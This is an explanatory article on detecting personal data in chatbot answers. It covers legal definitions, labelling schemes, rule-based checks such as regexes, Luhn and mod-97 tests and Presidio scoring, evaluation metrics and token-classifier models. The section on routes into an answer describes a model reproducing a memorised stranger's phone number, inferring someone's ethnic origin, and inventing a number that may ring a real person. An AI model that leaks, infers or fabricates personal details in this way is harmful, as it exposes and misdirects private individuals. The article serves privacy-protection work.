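# Detecting personal data in the output of language models

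## Personal data, its entity types and its routes into model output

Personal data detection is the task of finding details in text that identify a person or say something about them, such as names, birth dates, addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers. Organisations use it on support tickets, medical records and system logs before storing or sharing them. A newer use is checking the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because those answers can include a stranger's phone number. A program that detects personal data is called a detector. A detector that checks a model's answers before the reader sees them, and has a rule for handling matches, is called an output filter.

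Here is an invented sentence of the kind a chatbot might produce:

> Anna Kowalska was born on 03/04/1987, lives in Leeds and can be reached on 07700 900142.

### What the law counts as personal

Article 4(1) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) defines "personal data" as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", meaning a living human being and not a company. A person can be identified directly or indirectly, through such things as a name, an identification number, location data, an online identifier or factors specific to their physical, genetic, economic or cultural identity. Because the definition covers any information "relating to" a person, once it is clear who Anna Kowalska is, everything else in a sentence about her is also personal data, including the fact that she lives in Leeds, even though hundreds of thousands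 of other people live there.

That definition is under negotiation. The European Commission proposed an amendment under which data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states had agreed to keep the existing wording, and that talks between the institutions could begin once the European Parliament had settled its own position.

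Most detectors and papers use an American term, personally identifiable information (PII). NIST's *personally identifiable information*, a glossary entry from the American standards agency, collects several official definitions. The most frequent comes from a 2016 Office of Management and Budget circular, which defines PII as information that can "distinguish or trace an individual's identity", alone or in combination with other information linked or linkable to that individual. This definition tests whether a detail helps to find out who someone is, while the European one tests whether it concerns someone identifiable. The fact that Anna Kowalska dislikes coriander is personal data under the European test, but hardly PII under the 2016 wording. An older definition in the same entry is much closer to the European one because it also includes medical, educational, financial and employment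 information linked to a person.

Under both definitions, whether a string of characters is personal data depends on more than the characters themselves. According to Health.mil's *What is Personally Identifiable Information (PII)?* (2021), a page from the American military health system, information that is not PII can become PII whenever additional information becomes public. A detector that reads only the text lacks that additional information, so what it marks can only approximate the legal category.

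### Direct identifiers, quasi-identifiers and special categories

NIST's *direct identifier* entry defines the term as an attribute that by itself enables unique identification of a person "within a specific operational context". A passport number identifies one person almost anywhere, but the name "Anna Kowalska" does so only in some contexts, since it belongs to one person in a Leeds dental practice and to a great many in Poland. It is convenient to count personal email addresses and mobile numbers as direct identifiers too, since anyone who has one can contact its owner without knowing anything else.

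A quasi-identifier is a detail that many people share but that helps to single someone out when combined with other details, because each one shrinks the group of people who fit. Birth dates and towns are the usual examples. NIST's (2023) guidance on de-identifying government datasets gives the case of a pregnant, unemployed veteran, who is far easier to identify in data restricted to Baltimore County, Maryland, than in data covering all of North America.

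Special category data is a legal class defined by subject matter, regardless of how well a detail identifies someone. Article 9(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers data that reveals a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The regulation prohibits processing any of this data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. "Has asthma" does not identify anyone by itself, but it falls under this prohibition when attached to a name. None of the four details in the example sentence is special category data.

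### One sentence under three labelling schemes

A detector labels personal data by entity type, such as person name or phone number, and its builders choose how many types to distinguish. OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a small open model that marks 8 types. *GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) presents an even smaller model that marks 42. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of synthetic text in 25 languages, annotated with 51 types and a sensitivity tier for each mention.

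The table applies the schemes to the example sentence. A span is the exact stretch of characters marked. Positions start at zero, and the second number is the position just after the last character.

| Span | Kind of detail | 8 types (OpenAI) | 42 types (Zaratiana and colleagues) | 51 types (Vats and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Kowalska (0–13) | direct identifier | `private_person` | `full_name`, with `first_name` and `last_name` inside it | `Full_Name`, with `First_Given_Name` and `Last_Family_Name` inside it; medium tier |
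| 03/04/1987 (26–36) | quasi-identifier | `private_date` | `date_of_birth` | `Date_of_Birth`; high tier |
| Leeds (47–52) | quasi-identifier | `private_address` | `city` | city; low tier |
| 07700 900142 (75–87) | direct identifier | `private_phone` | `phone_number` | phone number; medium tier |

The 8-type scheme yields four spans, and the other two yield six, because a name can hold smaller names inside it. This affects what an operator can do. With 42 types a filter can mask the surname and keep "Anna", or hide birth dates while leaving the date of an invoice alone, since `document_date` and `transaction_date` are types of their own. With 8 types, a rule that masks street addresses will also take "Leeds" whenever the detector marks it. (A bare town is a borderline case of what OpenAI describes as "a specific location or address", but the company itself mapped another dataset's city labels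 to this type.)

A longer list can cover kinds of data that a shorter one omits, as well as dividing the same data more finely. If the sentence went on to say that Anna Kowalska has asthma, only the 51-type scheme would have a place for it, because the other two have no type for health, religion or any other special category. Those two do have types for passwords and API keys, the codes that let one program use another, although a company's API key need not relate to any person. They therefore leave out some data that the law treats as personal and can include data that it does not.

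Vats and colleagues put birth dates in the high tier, next to religion and health, because a birth date makes it easy to link records about the same person. That is a judgement about risk, and the GDPR does not treat a birth date as special category data. People also find tiers hard to assign. Two annotators who checked 510 entities from the test set disagreed substantially only on the tier. They agreed on the tier for 90.5% of entities, but Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.25.

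Every list of types has a label policy, which sets the rules for which mentions count. OpenAI counts a phone number only when it belongs to a private person, and does not count placeholders. Vats and colleagues count a placeholder such as "[NAME]" as an obfuscated mention that a detector ought to find, so a detector that ignores it is wrong under their policy but right under OpenAI's. They also annotate hypothetical mentions, but flag them as not really disclosed.

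### Four routes into an answer

The most common case appears to be repetition, where the model copies a detail it has just received into its answer. The detail may come from the user's prompt, a document retrieved by search, or the result of a tool such as a customer database. For example, a letting agent pastes in a tenancy application and asks for a summary, and the model's answer includes the sentence about Anna Kowalska.

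Memorised data comes from the training text. Suppose a choir in Leeds put its contact list online and the page ended up in a training set. Years later, a user asks how to join a choir in Leeds, and the answer ends with Anna Kowalska's mobile number from that list, which nobody in the conversation had supplied.

A model can also infer a detail that no text states. A user pastes in some anonymous forum posts that mention a late train to Headingley, a fortieth birthday next April and a grandmother in Kraków, and asks what the writer is like. The model answers that she probably lives in Leeds, was born in April 1987 and comes from a Polish family. The last detail concerns ethnic origin, so the answer contains special category data that no single post contained.

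Finally, the model can make the detail up. If a user asks for Anna Kowalska's phone number and the model doesn't have it, the model generates eleven digits in the right format. The number may belong to nobody, or to a stranger who then gets calls meant for her. Invented details can still be personal data. According to *What is Personal Data*, a guide from City St George's, a London university, information that seems to relate to a particular individual is personal data even if it is factually wrong or is about somebody else. Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union regulation also requires personal data to be accurate, and requires reasonable steps to erase or correct inaccurate data.

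The phone number looks the same on all these routes, so a detector that receives only the finished answer cannot tell them apart, even though the right response may well depend on the route. Masking the number in the letting agent's summary protects nobody, since the agent supplied it and probably needs it, but a filter is meant to catch numbers from the choir's old contact list.

### From text to spans to a decision

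All detectors take in text and return a list of spans, each with an entity type, usually with its start and end positions, and often with a confidence score. For the example sentence, one entry would give characters 75 to 87, the type "phone number" and a score of 0.97. Separate software then applies a rule to the list.

The model from Zaratiana and colleagues can attach a confidence score to each span, and it discards spans that score below a threshold the operator sets (0.5 in their sample code). The sample output for Privacy Filter contains no score per span. Its operator can adjust how readily the model starts and continues a span by changing settings in the step that assembles individual labels into spans. A general-purpose language model returns the text of each personal detail but does not always give reliable positions, so Vats and colleagues searched the original text for each returned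 string to locate it.

Detecting personal data is separate from deciding what to do with it. OpenAI describes Privacy Filter as a component that identifies candidate spans, and leaves it to the surrounding system to mask, remove or replace them, raise an alert, or send the text to a human reviewer. For a chatbot's answer, the system can block the whole answer, let it pass unchanged, or mask the personal data, as in "[PERSON] was born on [DATE], lives in [ADDRESS] and can be reached on [PHONE]". An operator might well mask the phone number but let the town through, which is possible only if the scheme assigns them different entity types.

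### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a set of answers contains 10 true details, and a detector marks 12 spans, of which 8 are right. Precision is the share of marked spans that are right, 8/12 or 0.67. Recall is the share of true details that the detector found, 8/10 or 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 0.67 × 0.80) / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73

The 2 missed details reach the reader and expose the people they are about, while the 4 false marks hide harmless words and annoy the person who asked. F1 gives both kinds of error equal weight. A detector with precision 0.80 and recall 0.67 also has an F1 of 0.73, though it misses a third of the true details. F2, a variant that gives recall more weight, is 0.77 on the original figures. OpenAI considered both scores when choosing settings for its model.

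All of this assumes that someone has decided what "right" means. Say a detector handles the example sentence perfectly except that it marks "Kowalska" and leaves out "Anna". There are four true spans, if the nested names are left aside, and four marked ones. Three common matching rules give three results:

| Matching rule | What counts as right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span | same type, same start and same end | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
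| Partial span | same type, any overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Token | each word piece separately (here, each whole word) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

If a detector marks only "Kowalska" in "Anna Kowalska", exact scoring counts two errors, a false positive and a missed detail, while partial scoring counts none. Vats and colleagues also use a "fuzzy" rule, which requires an overlap of at least half of the shorter span. This rule would count no error either, because "Kowalska" lies wholly inside the true span. None of these measures is quite right for an output filter. A detector that marks "Anna Kowalska was" fails the exact test even though it leaks nothing, and one that marks only "Anna" passes the partial test even though it leaves the surname visible. Token-level recall comes closest to measuring what leaks, though it gives a long address more weight than a short name.

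In published results, the choice of matching rule can affect a score more than the choice of detector. On CredData, a collection of program code containing passwords and keys, OpenAI reported in April 2026 that Privacy Filter reached an F1 of 0.842 by token and 0.617 by exact span. The gap is wider on the 51-type test set, where Vats and colleagues tested the same model on 1,000 records and measured 0.512 under partial matching and 0.171 under exact matching. GLiNER, a forerunner of the 42-type model, scored lower than Privacy Filter under partial matching, at 0.320, but higher under exact matching, at 0.293. Part of Privacy Filter's drop probably comes from differing labelling schemes rather than the model, since a detector that marks a street and town as one address cannot match the boundaries of a test set that marks them separately.

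Those figures are micro-averages, which pool all spans, so frequent types affect the score most. A macro-average is the mean of the F1 scores for each type, so a rare type counts as much as names do. With partial matching, Privacy Filter's F1 falls from 0.512 as a micro-average to 0.254 as a macro-average, which is unsurprising given that the model has 8 labels and the test has 51.

The labels used to score a detector can be wrong. For PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic test set, OpenAI had a language model review the spans that Privacy Filter had marked but the labels had not. The reviewing model judged about 10,000 of these spans to be personal data, and human reviewers agreed with it on all 100 cases they checked. Excluding those spans from the count raised token precision from 0.940 to 0.968. The review covered only spans the filter had marked, so it could not find details that both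 the filter and the labels had missed, and the corrected score may still overstate the filter's performance.

### The rival views

People who build detectors disagree about how to find spans of personal data in text, and some doubt that spans are the right target. One approach uses written rules, which match number formats, run arithmetic checks on the digits and search for nearby words such as "phone". Another trains small models to classify names and numbers from context, using either a fixed set of labels or labels that the operator supplies with the text. A third prompts a general-purpose language model to list the personal data, which costs more per answer but needs no training on a fixed set of labels. Critics of all three argue that marking items one by one is inadequate, because details that are harmless alone can identify someone in combination, and because whether disclosing a detail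 is a breach depends on the setting. If they are right, an output filter has to judge disclosures as well as find strings, and a high F1 score is weak evidence that it works. Those who accept string detection as the goal still disagree about which method stays accurate when a clue is missing or a format is unusual, and about whether one multilingual model can replace separate rules for each country's names, dates and identity numbers.

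## Detection by rules, check digits and nearby words

A rule-based detector searches text for patterns that a programmer has written, such as eleven digits starting with 07. Rules need little computing power, so they can run inside the program that already holds the text. Arcjet's *Running PII detection locally with the Rampart NER model*, a post from a software security company, argues that sending a request to a cloud service "just to discover that it contains PII" is a bad trade for many applications. Zuplo's *Data Loss Prevention (DLP) Policy* describes a commercial product that checks both prompts and answers inside the gateway between an application and its AI models. The product masks, blocks or logs each match, depending on which rule found it.

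Rules also give the same result on the same text every time. When a rule makes a mistake, a programmer can find the line responsible and change it without affecting the rest. After testing Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector, Sabnis (2026) concluded that fixing its configuration was cheaper, faster and more predictable than changing a model. Presidio can also log the reason for each match, according to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference*. If an auditor asks why the filter masked "90210", the log shows which pattern matched, its starting score, the nearby word that raised the score and the final score.

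### A pattern for a phone number

A regular expression, or regex, is a short formula that describes a set of strings. This one describes British mobile numbers in a common layout:

`\b07\d{3} ?\d{6}\b`

The `\b` at each end requires a word boundary, so the pattern cannot match the middle of a longer number. `07` matches those two digits, `\d{3}` matches any three digits, the space and question mark match an optional space, and `\d{6}` matches six more digits. In the example sentence, the pattern matches "07700 900142", characters 75 to 87.

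The same pattern misses "+44 7700 900142" and "07700 900 142", and it matches an order number such as 07312 445908. A programmer can loosen it to `(\+44 ?|0)7([ -]?\d){9}\b`, which accepts the international prefix and allows a space or hyphen before most digits. The looser pattern matches both missed formats, but it also matches more strings that are not phone numbers and still misses "+44 (0)7700 900142".

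Many programmers use an existing library of national formats instead. The open-source Python tool scrubadub uses a port of Google's phone number library and looks for British or Canadian numbers depending on its locale setting, which specifies a language and a country.

### Luhn and mod-97

With some numbers, arithmetic can weed out lookalikes. A payment card number ends in a check digit, which the issuer calculates from the other digits by a method named after the IBM engineer Hans Peter Luhn. To test a number, double every second digit, starting with the one next to the last and moving left. If doubling gives a two-digit result, add its digits together, so that 18 becomes 9. The number passes if everything then adds up to a multiple of 10. The usual textbook example is 79927398713:

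| Digit | 7 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After doubling | 7 | 18 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 16 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| To be added | 7 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

The bottom row adds up to 70, so the number passes. If the final digit were 4, the total would be 71 and the number would fail. Whatever the first ten digits are, exactly one of the ten possible final digits works, so a random string of digits passes 1 time in 10. A log containing 10,000 random sixteen-digit order numbers would produce about 1,000 false matches for card numbers.

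International bank account numbers (IBANs) have a stricter check, known as mod-97. An IBAN begins with a two-letter country code and two check digits. Take GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32, a standard specimen:

1. Move the first four characters to the end: WEST12345698765432GB82.
2. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35: 3214282912345698765432161182.
3. Divide by 97. The IBAN passes if the remainder is 1, as it is here.

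Only one of the 97 possible remainders passes, so about 1 in 97 random strings would pass, or about 103 false alarms in 10,000. In practice there would be far fewer, because a string also needs a real country code and the right length for that country.

Check digits exist to catch typing errors. Changing any one digit of a valid card number makes it fail the Luhn test, so a filter that masks only numbers that pass the test will miss a card number with one wrong digit. For a sixteen-digit card, only 16 single-digit corrections would pass, and one of them gives the real number. Sabnis ran into a related problem when Presidio rejected the made-up card numbers in a set of test prompts. Sabnis recommends masking anything with the shape of a card number and keeping validation for tasks like fraud detection.

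Many identifiers get no check-digit test. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists such a test (a checksum) for British NHS numbers and Polish PESEL identity numbers, but only a pattern and nearby words for British National Insurance numbers, American passports and Italian driving licences.

### How Presidio scores a match

Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* describes Presidio as a collection of recognisers, each responsible for one or more entity types. A language-processing library first splits the text into words and reduces each word to its dictionary form. Each recogniser then returns candidate spans with scores between 0 and 1. If a type has a checksum, a candidate that passes scores 1, and one that fails scores 0 and is removed.

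For the other types much depends on clues, the nearby words that reveal what a value is. Microsoft's *Example 6* uses American zip codes. The pattern is little more than "five digits", so Microsoft gives it a base score of only 0.01. When one of the recogniser's clues stands nearby, Presidio applies this formula:

new score = min(1, max(old score + 0.35, 0.4))

In "My zip code is 90210", the nearby word "zip" adds 0.35 to the number's starting score of 0.01. The sum, 0.36, is below the minimum of 0.4 for a match with a clue word, so the score becomes 0.4. An operator can change both the amount added and the minimum. If the clue added 0.45 instead of 0.35, the score would be 0.46.

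Whether a score of 0.4 is enough for a match to be reported depends on the operator's threshold. The default threshold is 0, which reports even the bare five digits at 0.01. A threshold of 0.35 reports the zip code only if there is a supporting word nearby, and a threshold of 0.6 excludes it either way. Sabnis discusses the last two settings and says an organisation's compliance team should choose between them based on how much risk the organisation accepts.

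By default, Presidio looks for clues only in the five words before a match, ignoring function words such as "on". It therefore doesn't raise the score of "90210" in "90210 is my zip code". It also doesn't raise the score of the phone number in the example sentence if the clues are "phone", "mobile" and "call", because the only hint before the number is "reached".

Chatbot answers make this worse, because the words that identify the data may be in the question. If a user asks for Anna Kowalska's phone number, the whole answer may be "07700 900142". Presidio accepts extra context words alongside the text. In Microsoft's example, the text "My code is 90210" comes from a database column called "zip", and passing in the column name raises the score for 90210. An operator could pass in words from the user's question in the same way.

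The comparison itself is crude. A clue counts if it appears anywhere inside a nearby word, and the clues for Italian identity cards include "cie", the abbreviation for the electronic card. Those three letters also occur in "società", the Italian for "company", so a company's nine-character reference code can rise from 0.01 to 0.4 as a supposed identity card. Clues of more than one word have the opposite problem. The recogniser for Australian tax file numbers lists "tax file number" as a clue, but the default software compares single words, so that phrase in the text never counts. (The abbreviation "TFN" does, and the number has a checksum anyway.)

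### Hotwords in Google's system

Google's Sensitive Data Protection, a commercial service, calls nearby clue words "hotwords" and rates matches from VERY_UNLIKELY to VERY_LIKELY. In an example from Google Cloud's *Customizing match likelihood*, the medical record number 123-4-56789 rates as POSSIBLE by itself, but "MRN 123-4-56789" rates as VERY_LIKELY because the sample rule looks for "MRN" or "medical" in the ten characters before the match. A rule can set a fixed level, as this one does, or raise or lower the rating by a number of steps. Lowering the rating is useful for an output filter. For example, the word "order" before an eleven-digit number is evidence that it is not a phone number.

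The operator chooses how far from the match to look, up to a total of 1,000 characters in Google Cloud's system, and that window includes the match itself. A phone number's area code can therefore serve as the hotword, for example when it is the code of a company's local office. Microsoft's *Sensitive information types in Exchange Server* sets the distance at 300 characters for American bank routing numbers and assigns 75% confidence when the pattern and a keyword both occur within it. A wide window can include clues that Presidio's five words would miss, but in an answer full of numbers, it can also lead the system to link a clue to the wrong number.

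### Why names need something else

A pattern for two capitalised words in a row matches "Anna Kowalska", but it also matches "West Yorkshire" and "Dear Anna". It misses "anna kowalska" in lower case and anyone with a single name. Making the pattern stricter or looser only exchanges one kind of error for the other, because spelling alone doesn't show whether a word is a name. Arcjet points out in its post that a name like "Alex" has no checksum, and that street names pose the same problem.

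One remedy is a list of known names, which is quick to search and easy to inspect. But lists miss rare names, and they contain words like Mark, Rose and Will that usually mean something else. The other remedy is a named-entity model, which learns from labelled text to recognise people, places and organisations by their context. Presidio is often called a rule-based detector, but it combines rules with a named-entity model, which it uses for names and locations and takes by default from the open-source library spaCy. In sample output from deepset, a company whose software can run Presidio, "Alice" scores 0.85 and her email address scores 1.0. Presidio fills in 0.85 by default when the model supplies no score, so it does not measure how likely "Alice" is to be a name.

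Another Microsoft product, the data catalogue Purview, combines regular expressions with machine learning and Bloom filters, which are compact tables for checking whether a word is on a long list. Microsoft applies its classifications for person names, birth dates and American phone numbers only to structured data such as spreadsheets, not to documents. Chatbots usually answer in paragraphs, where a single name is much harder to recognise than a column of names in a spreadsheet.

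### Rampart

In June 2026 the National Design Studio, a US government office, released Rampart, an open-source detector that explicitly divides the work between rules, which handle certain numbers, and a small model, which handles names and streets. It runs in a web browser and masks personal data in what a user types before the text reaches a chatbot. It therefore filters prompts, not answers, but finding personal data is the same task in both. Groot and Coristine (2026) give its size as 14.7 MB and its typical running time as 3.9 milliseconds on a graphics processor in *Introducing Rampart*. At 10 megabits per second it would download in about 12 seconds, compared with the 38 minutes they calculate for OpenAI's Privacy Filter.

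National Design Studio's *Rampart*, the documentation for the model, describes rules that run first and cover Social Security numbers, payment cards, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses. The software replaces the card, Social Security and IP numbers with markers before the model runs, so the model never has to classify those digits. The model then labels the remaining text using 17 entity types, none of which covers dates. The operator's software masks every labelled entity except cities, states and postcodes. Ideally, the example sentence would become "[GIVEN_NAME_1] [SURNAME_1] was born on 03/04/1987, lives in Leeds and can be reached on [PHONE_1]", with both quasi-identifiers still in place.

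In their launch post, Groot and Coristine say the rules also detect phone numbers, bank routing numbers and government identity numbers. According to the documentation, which is probably more reliable, the model handles all of these because they have no checksum. *rampart-mlx*, sledgedev's independent rebuild for Apple computers, has rules for only the same five types as the documentation. The documentation's reason is not quite right, because American routing numbers do have a check digit. So do IBANs, which Rampart also leaves to the model, so its rules could cover more types.

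The rules vary in strength. Card numbers have to pass the Luhn check-digit test, but Social Security numbers have no check digit. The rebuild rejects those that begin with 000, 666 or 9, have 00 as the middle group, or have 0000 as the last group. About 89% of random numbers in the 123-45-6789 layout would pass these checks, so the rule relies mostly on the hyphens to distinguish Social Security numbers from other numbers.

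National Design Studio tested the whole system on 30,000 rows of OpenPII, a synthetic dataset, in seven European languages. It counted a private detail as caught if it no longer appeared in the masked text. By that measure Rampart missed 2,082 of 131,707 details, a recall of 98.4%, compared with 97.4% for Privacy Filter and 65% for Presidio. Rampart was not trained on the test rows, but it was trained on about 1.4 million other rows of the same dataset, which may well explain its lead of one percentage point over Privacy Filter. With exact span matching, which also penalises harmless boundary errors, Rampart's F1 was only 0.528.

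The model's weakest reported result on numbers is for passports, driving licences, case numbers and similar identifiers, which no rule covers. It caught about 67.6% of them. National Design Studio advises anyone who handles many such numbers to add rules for their formats, which is good evidence in favour of using rules. No rule covers names either, and the model finds few of those written in non-Latin scripts. Groot and Coristine call Rampart an alpha product and a first line of defence.

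### What nobody has listed

The main objection to rules is that they find only what someone has thought to list. In *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models*, Singh and Narayanan (2025) give the example of payment IDs in India's Unified Payments Interface, which look like "abcd@okicici". Detectors mark them as email addresses, probably because of the @ sign. Singh and Narayanan also note that card numbers can have 12 to 19 digits, so a pattern written for four groups of four misses many of them. A string of ten letters and digits, they add, could be a password, passport number, driving licence number or tax number.

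A programmer can fix each of these once someone has noticed it, and Presidio lets operators add their own recognisers. But an output filter has to deal with whatever a language model writes, including a phone number spelled out in words. Statements such as "her grandmother came from Kraków" or "she has asthma" have no fixed format for a rule to match. Thoughtworks (2026), a consultancy whose teams have used Presidio alongside language models at large companies, recommends trying it but warns that it is not foolproof.

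Defenders of rules can reply that the listed types cover most of what the law requires an organisation to protect, which is fair when the law is itself a list. The American health privacy rules, for example, offer two methods of de-identification, one of which is to remove 18 kinds of identifier from a patient's record. Most of the 18 are numbers, addresses or dates that suit pattern matching, but the list also includes names and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

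The reply is much weaker under the GDPR, which does not define personal data by a list and whose special categories, such as health and religion, have no fixed format. Presidio has a type for nationality, religion and political group, but it relies on the named-entity model rather than a pattern. Even a longer list of types would not settle the legal question. OpenAI warns that even its trained filter is neither an anonymisation tool nor a compliance certification.

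## Detection by small trained models

"Will" is a name in "Will rang about the flat" but not in "Will the flat be ready?" A small model trained on labelled examples can distinguish the two uses from the nearby words. Large general-purpose models can do this too, but most organisations access them through another company's servers, so checking text for personal data would mean sending that data to the other company.

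OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026 to get around this problem. The model does only this task, runs on a laptop or in a web browser, and labels a whole text in one pass. According to OpenAI, it can also tell public details, which should stay, from those that relate to a private individual. The example OpenAI published at the launch, a business email, is imperfect evidence for that. The masked version correctly hides the sender's phone number and email address, but it also hides a product's launch date and a project file number. Neither seems to fit the model's definitions, which cover dates that identify a private person and numbers that identify an account.

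### From text generator to token classifier

OpenAI first trained a generative language model similar in design to its open gpt-oss models but smaller. Such a model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. This stage needs no labelled personal data.

OpenAI then replaced the final layer, which scored the whole vocabulary, with one that scores 33 labels. It also changed which tokens the model can use at each position. A generative model can use only the earlier tokens because it has not produced the later ones yet, so it would have to label "Anna" in the example sentence without using "was born". The converted model can use 128 tokens on each side, a window of 257 including the token itself. Each of the model's eight layers has this limit, so information can in principle travel about 1,000 tokens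 in either direction, 128 per layer. In practice, recall drops when a clue is far from the value it explains. Finally, OpenAI trained the model on labelled text to give each token the right label.

The result is a token classifier, which labels every token of a text in a single pass. A generative model has to list the personal data one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network.

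Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only about 50 million of them for each token. Each layer contains 128 small networks, or "experts", and sends each token through four of them. This reduces computation, but all the experts must still be stored because the next token may use a different four. The download page, OpenAI's *privacy-filter*, lists a 2.8 GB file for the main version and a separate version for browsers.

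### Boundary tags

Entity types alone would not show where one span ends and the next begins. If a contact list contains "Anna Kowalska Piotr Nowak" with no commas, four "person" labels in a row could mean one person, two or four. Privacy Filter's labels therefore also give each token's position in its span: B for the beginning, I for inside, E for the end, and S for a single token that is a whole span. Tokens outside any span are labeled O. Eight types with four positions each, plus O, make 33 labels.

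Here is the example sentence with the labels a perfect detector would give it. The division into tokens is simplified.

| Tokens | Labels |
|---|---|
| Anna / Kowal / ska | `B-private_person`, `I-private_person`, `E-private_person` |
| was / born / on | O, O, O |
| 03 / /04/ / 1987 | `B-private_date`, `I-private_date`, `E-private_date` |
| lives / in | O, O |
| Leeds | `S-private_address` |
| and / can / be / reached / on | O, O, O, O, O |
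| 07700 / 900142 | `B-private_phone`, `E-private_phone` |

Some sequences of labels are invalid. After a B or an I, the next label has to be an I or an E of the same type. After an O, E or S, it has to be an O, B or S. A text cannot begin or end partway through a span.

Spans built from tokens can start and end only at token boundaries. If the tokeniser joins the last digit of an identity number to the full stop after it, as in "2.", the filter has to mask both or neither. Graehl (2026), in *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, checked an early version of another token classifier and found that only 92% of the true spans began and ended at token boundaries. Graehl added a small second model that can move each end of a span by one character, which raised exact-span F1 from 0.746 to 0.763 on text that language models had labelled.

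### Viterbi decoding

The simplest way to turn scores into labels is to take the highest-scoring label for each token separately, but this can split a name in two. Suppose the text is "Anna Kowalska", each word is one token, and the model gives the (invented) scores below. The table omits the labels for the other seven types, which all score much lower.

| Label | Anna | Kowalska |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0.5 | 1.0 |
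| B-private_person | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| I-private_person | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| E-private_person | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| S-private_person | **2.4** | **1.5** |

The best label for "Anna" is S, which marks a complete name. "Kowalska" is best labeled E (2.6), the end of a name, but no word is labeled as the beginning of that name. Software that discards incomplete spans would mask "Anna" and leave the surname visible.

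A constrained decoder compares whole sequences and considers only the legal ones. For two tokens and one type there are five:

| Sequence | Meaning | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| B, E | one name, "Anna Kowalska" | 2.0 + 2.6 = 4.6 |
| S, S | two separate names | 2.4 + 1.5 = 3.9 |
| S, O | only "Anna" is a name | 2.4 + 1.0 = 3.4 |
| O, S | only "Kowalska" is a name | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 |
| O, O | no name | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 |

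The sequence S, E would total 5.0, but it is illegal, so the filter chooses B, E and masks the full name. "Anna" scored lower as a beginning than as a single name, but "Kowalska" scored high enough as an ending to make up the difference.

Listing every label sequence is impossible for longer texts, since 1,000 tokens with 33 possible labels each have 33 to the power of 1,000 combinations. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best sequence without listing them all. It works from left to right, and for each label the current token could have, it keeps only the best legal sequence that ends in that label. For example, a sequence that labels "Kowalska" S could label "Anna" O or S. The scores so far are 2.0 with O and 3.9 with S, so the algorithm drops the sequence with O. This is safe because the scores of later tokens depend only on the label at "Kowalska" and would add the same amount to both. For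 1,000 tokens, the algorithm needs at most about 1.1 million comparisons (33 × 33 × 1,000), which is little work for a computer.

Other developers use much the same method. The baseline detector in *DialogPII* (2026), a dataset of synthetic conversations in 11 languages, also uses Viterbi decoding, but adds a conditional random field, a layer that learns from the training data how likely each label is to follow another. The extra layer may not help much. Graehl cites a 2020 comparison in which simply forbidding illegal label sequences did about as well on three of four datasets.

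OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter has an F1 of 0.960 by token and 0.926 by exact span on the test portion of PII-Masking-300k. After the correction for missing labels, the figures are 0.974 and 0.942. OpenAI did not train the model on that dataset.

### Trading precision for recall

In the totals above, all legal steps from one label to the next count equally. Privacy Filter's decoder also has six settings, one for each of six kinds of step, and it adds a setting's value to a sequence's score each time that step occurs. Software Mansion's *Interface*, documentation from a company whose programming library supports the model, lists the steps: staying outside, entering a span, continuing a span, ending it, going back outside, and going straight into another span. All six settings are zero by default.

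Suppose "Leeds" scores 1.6 as O and 1.2 as a single-token address. With the default settings, the filter leaves the word unmasked. If the operator sets the value for entering a span to 0.5, the address score rises to 1.7 and the filter masks "Leeds". But the setting applies to all text, so it can lower precision while raising recall. In "her will names two heirs", the word "will" might score 1.4 as O and 1.0 as a person's name. The new setting raises the name score to 1.5, and the filter masks an ordinary word.

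Software Mansion's documentation for this setting contradicts itself, so anyone changing the value should test the effect. The general rule says that positive values encourage a step, but the note on entering a span recommends negative values for higher recall. Under the general rule, negative values would make the filter miss more personal data.

The six settings apply to all 8 types at once, so an operator cannot use them to make the filter more sensitive to phone numbers than to towns. Graehl uses a simpler control, a single number added to every O score, and raising it makes the detector mark less. Neither method needs retraining, and an operator can try dozens of values on the same test texts in an afternoon.

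### Entity types supplied with the text

A label-conditioned extractor has no fixed final layer with one output per label. It receives the names of the wanted types as input, together with the text. *GLiNER* (2023) introduced the design that GLiNER2-PII, the 42-type model released in May 2026, builds on. The input consists of the type names, each after a special marker, then a separator, then the text. The network processes all of it together and computes a vector, which is a list of numbers, for every type and for every candidate span. It then compares the two:

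φ(i, j, t) = σ(S<sub>ij</sub> · q<sub>t</sub>)

Here S<sub>ij</sub> is the vector for the span from token i to token j, and q<sub>t</sub> is the vector for type t. Their dot product, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, is large when the span and type match. The function σ maps this sum to a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as the probability that the span is of that type.

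The example sentence has 16 words, so it has 136 possible spans, though an extractor can skip the very long ones. For the type `full_name`, "Anna Kowalska" might score 0.97 and "Kowalska was" 0.02. For `last_name`, "Kowalska" might score 0.94. With a threshold of 0.5, the extractor returns both the full name and the surname inside it. It needs no boundary tags because it scores whole spans.

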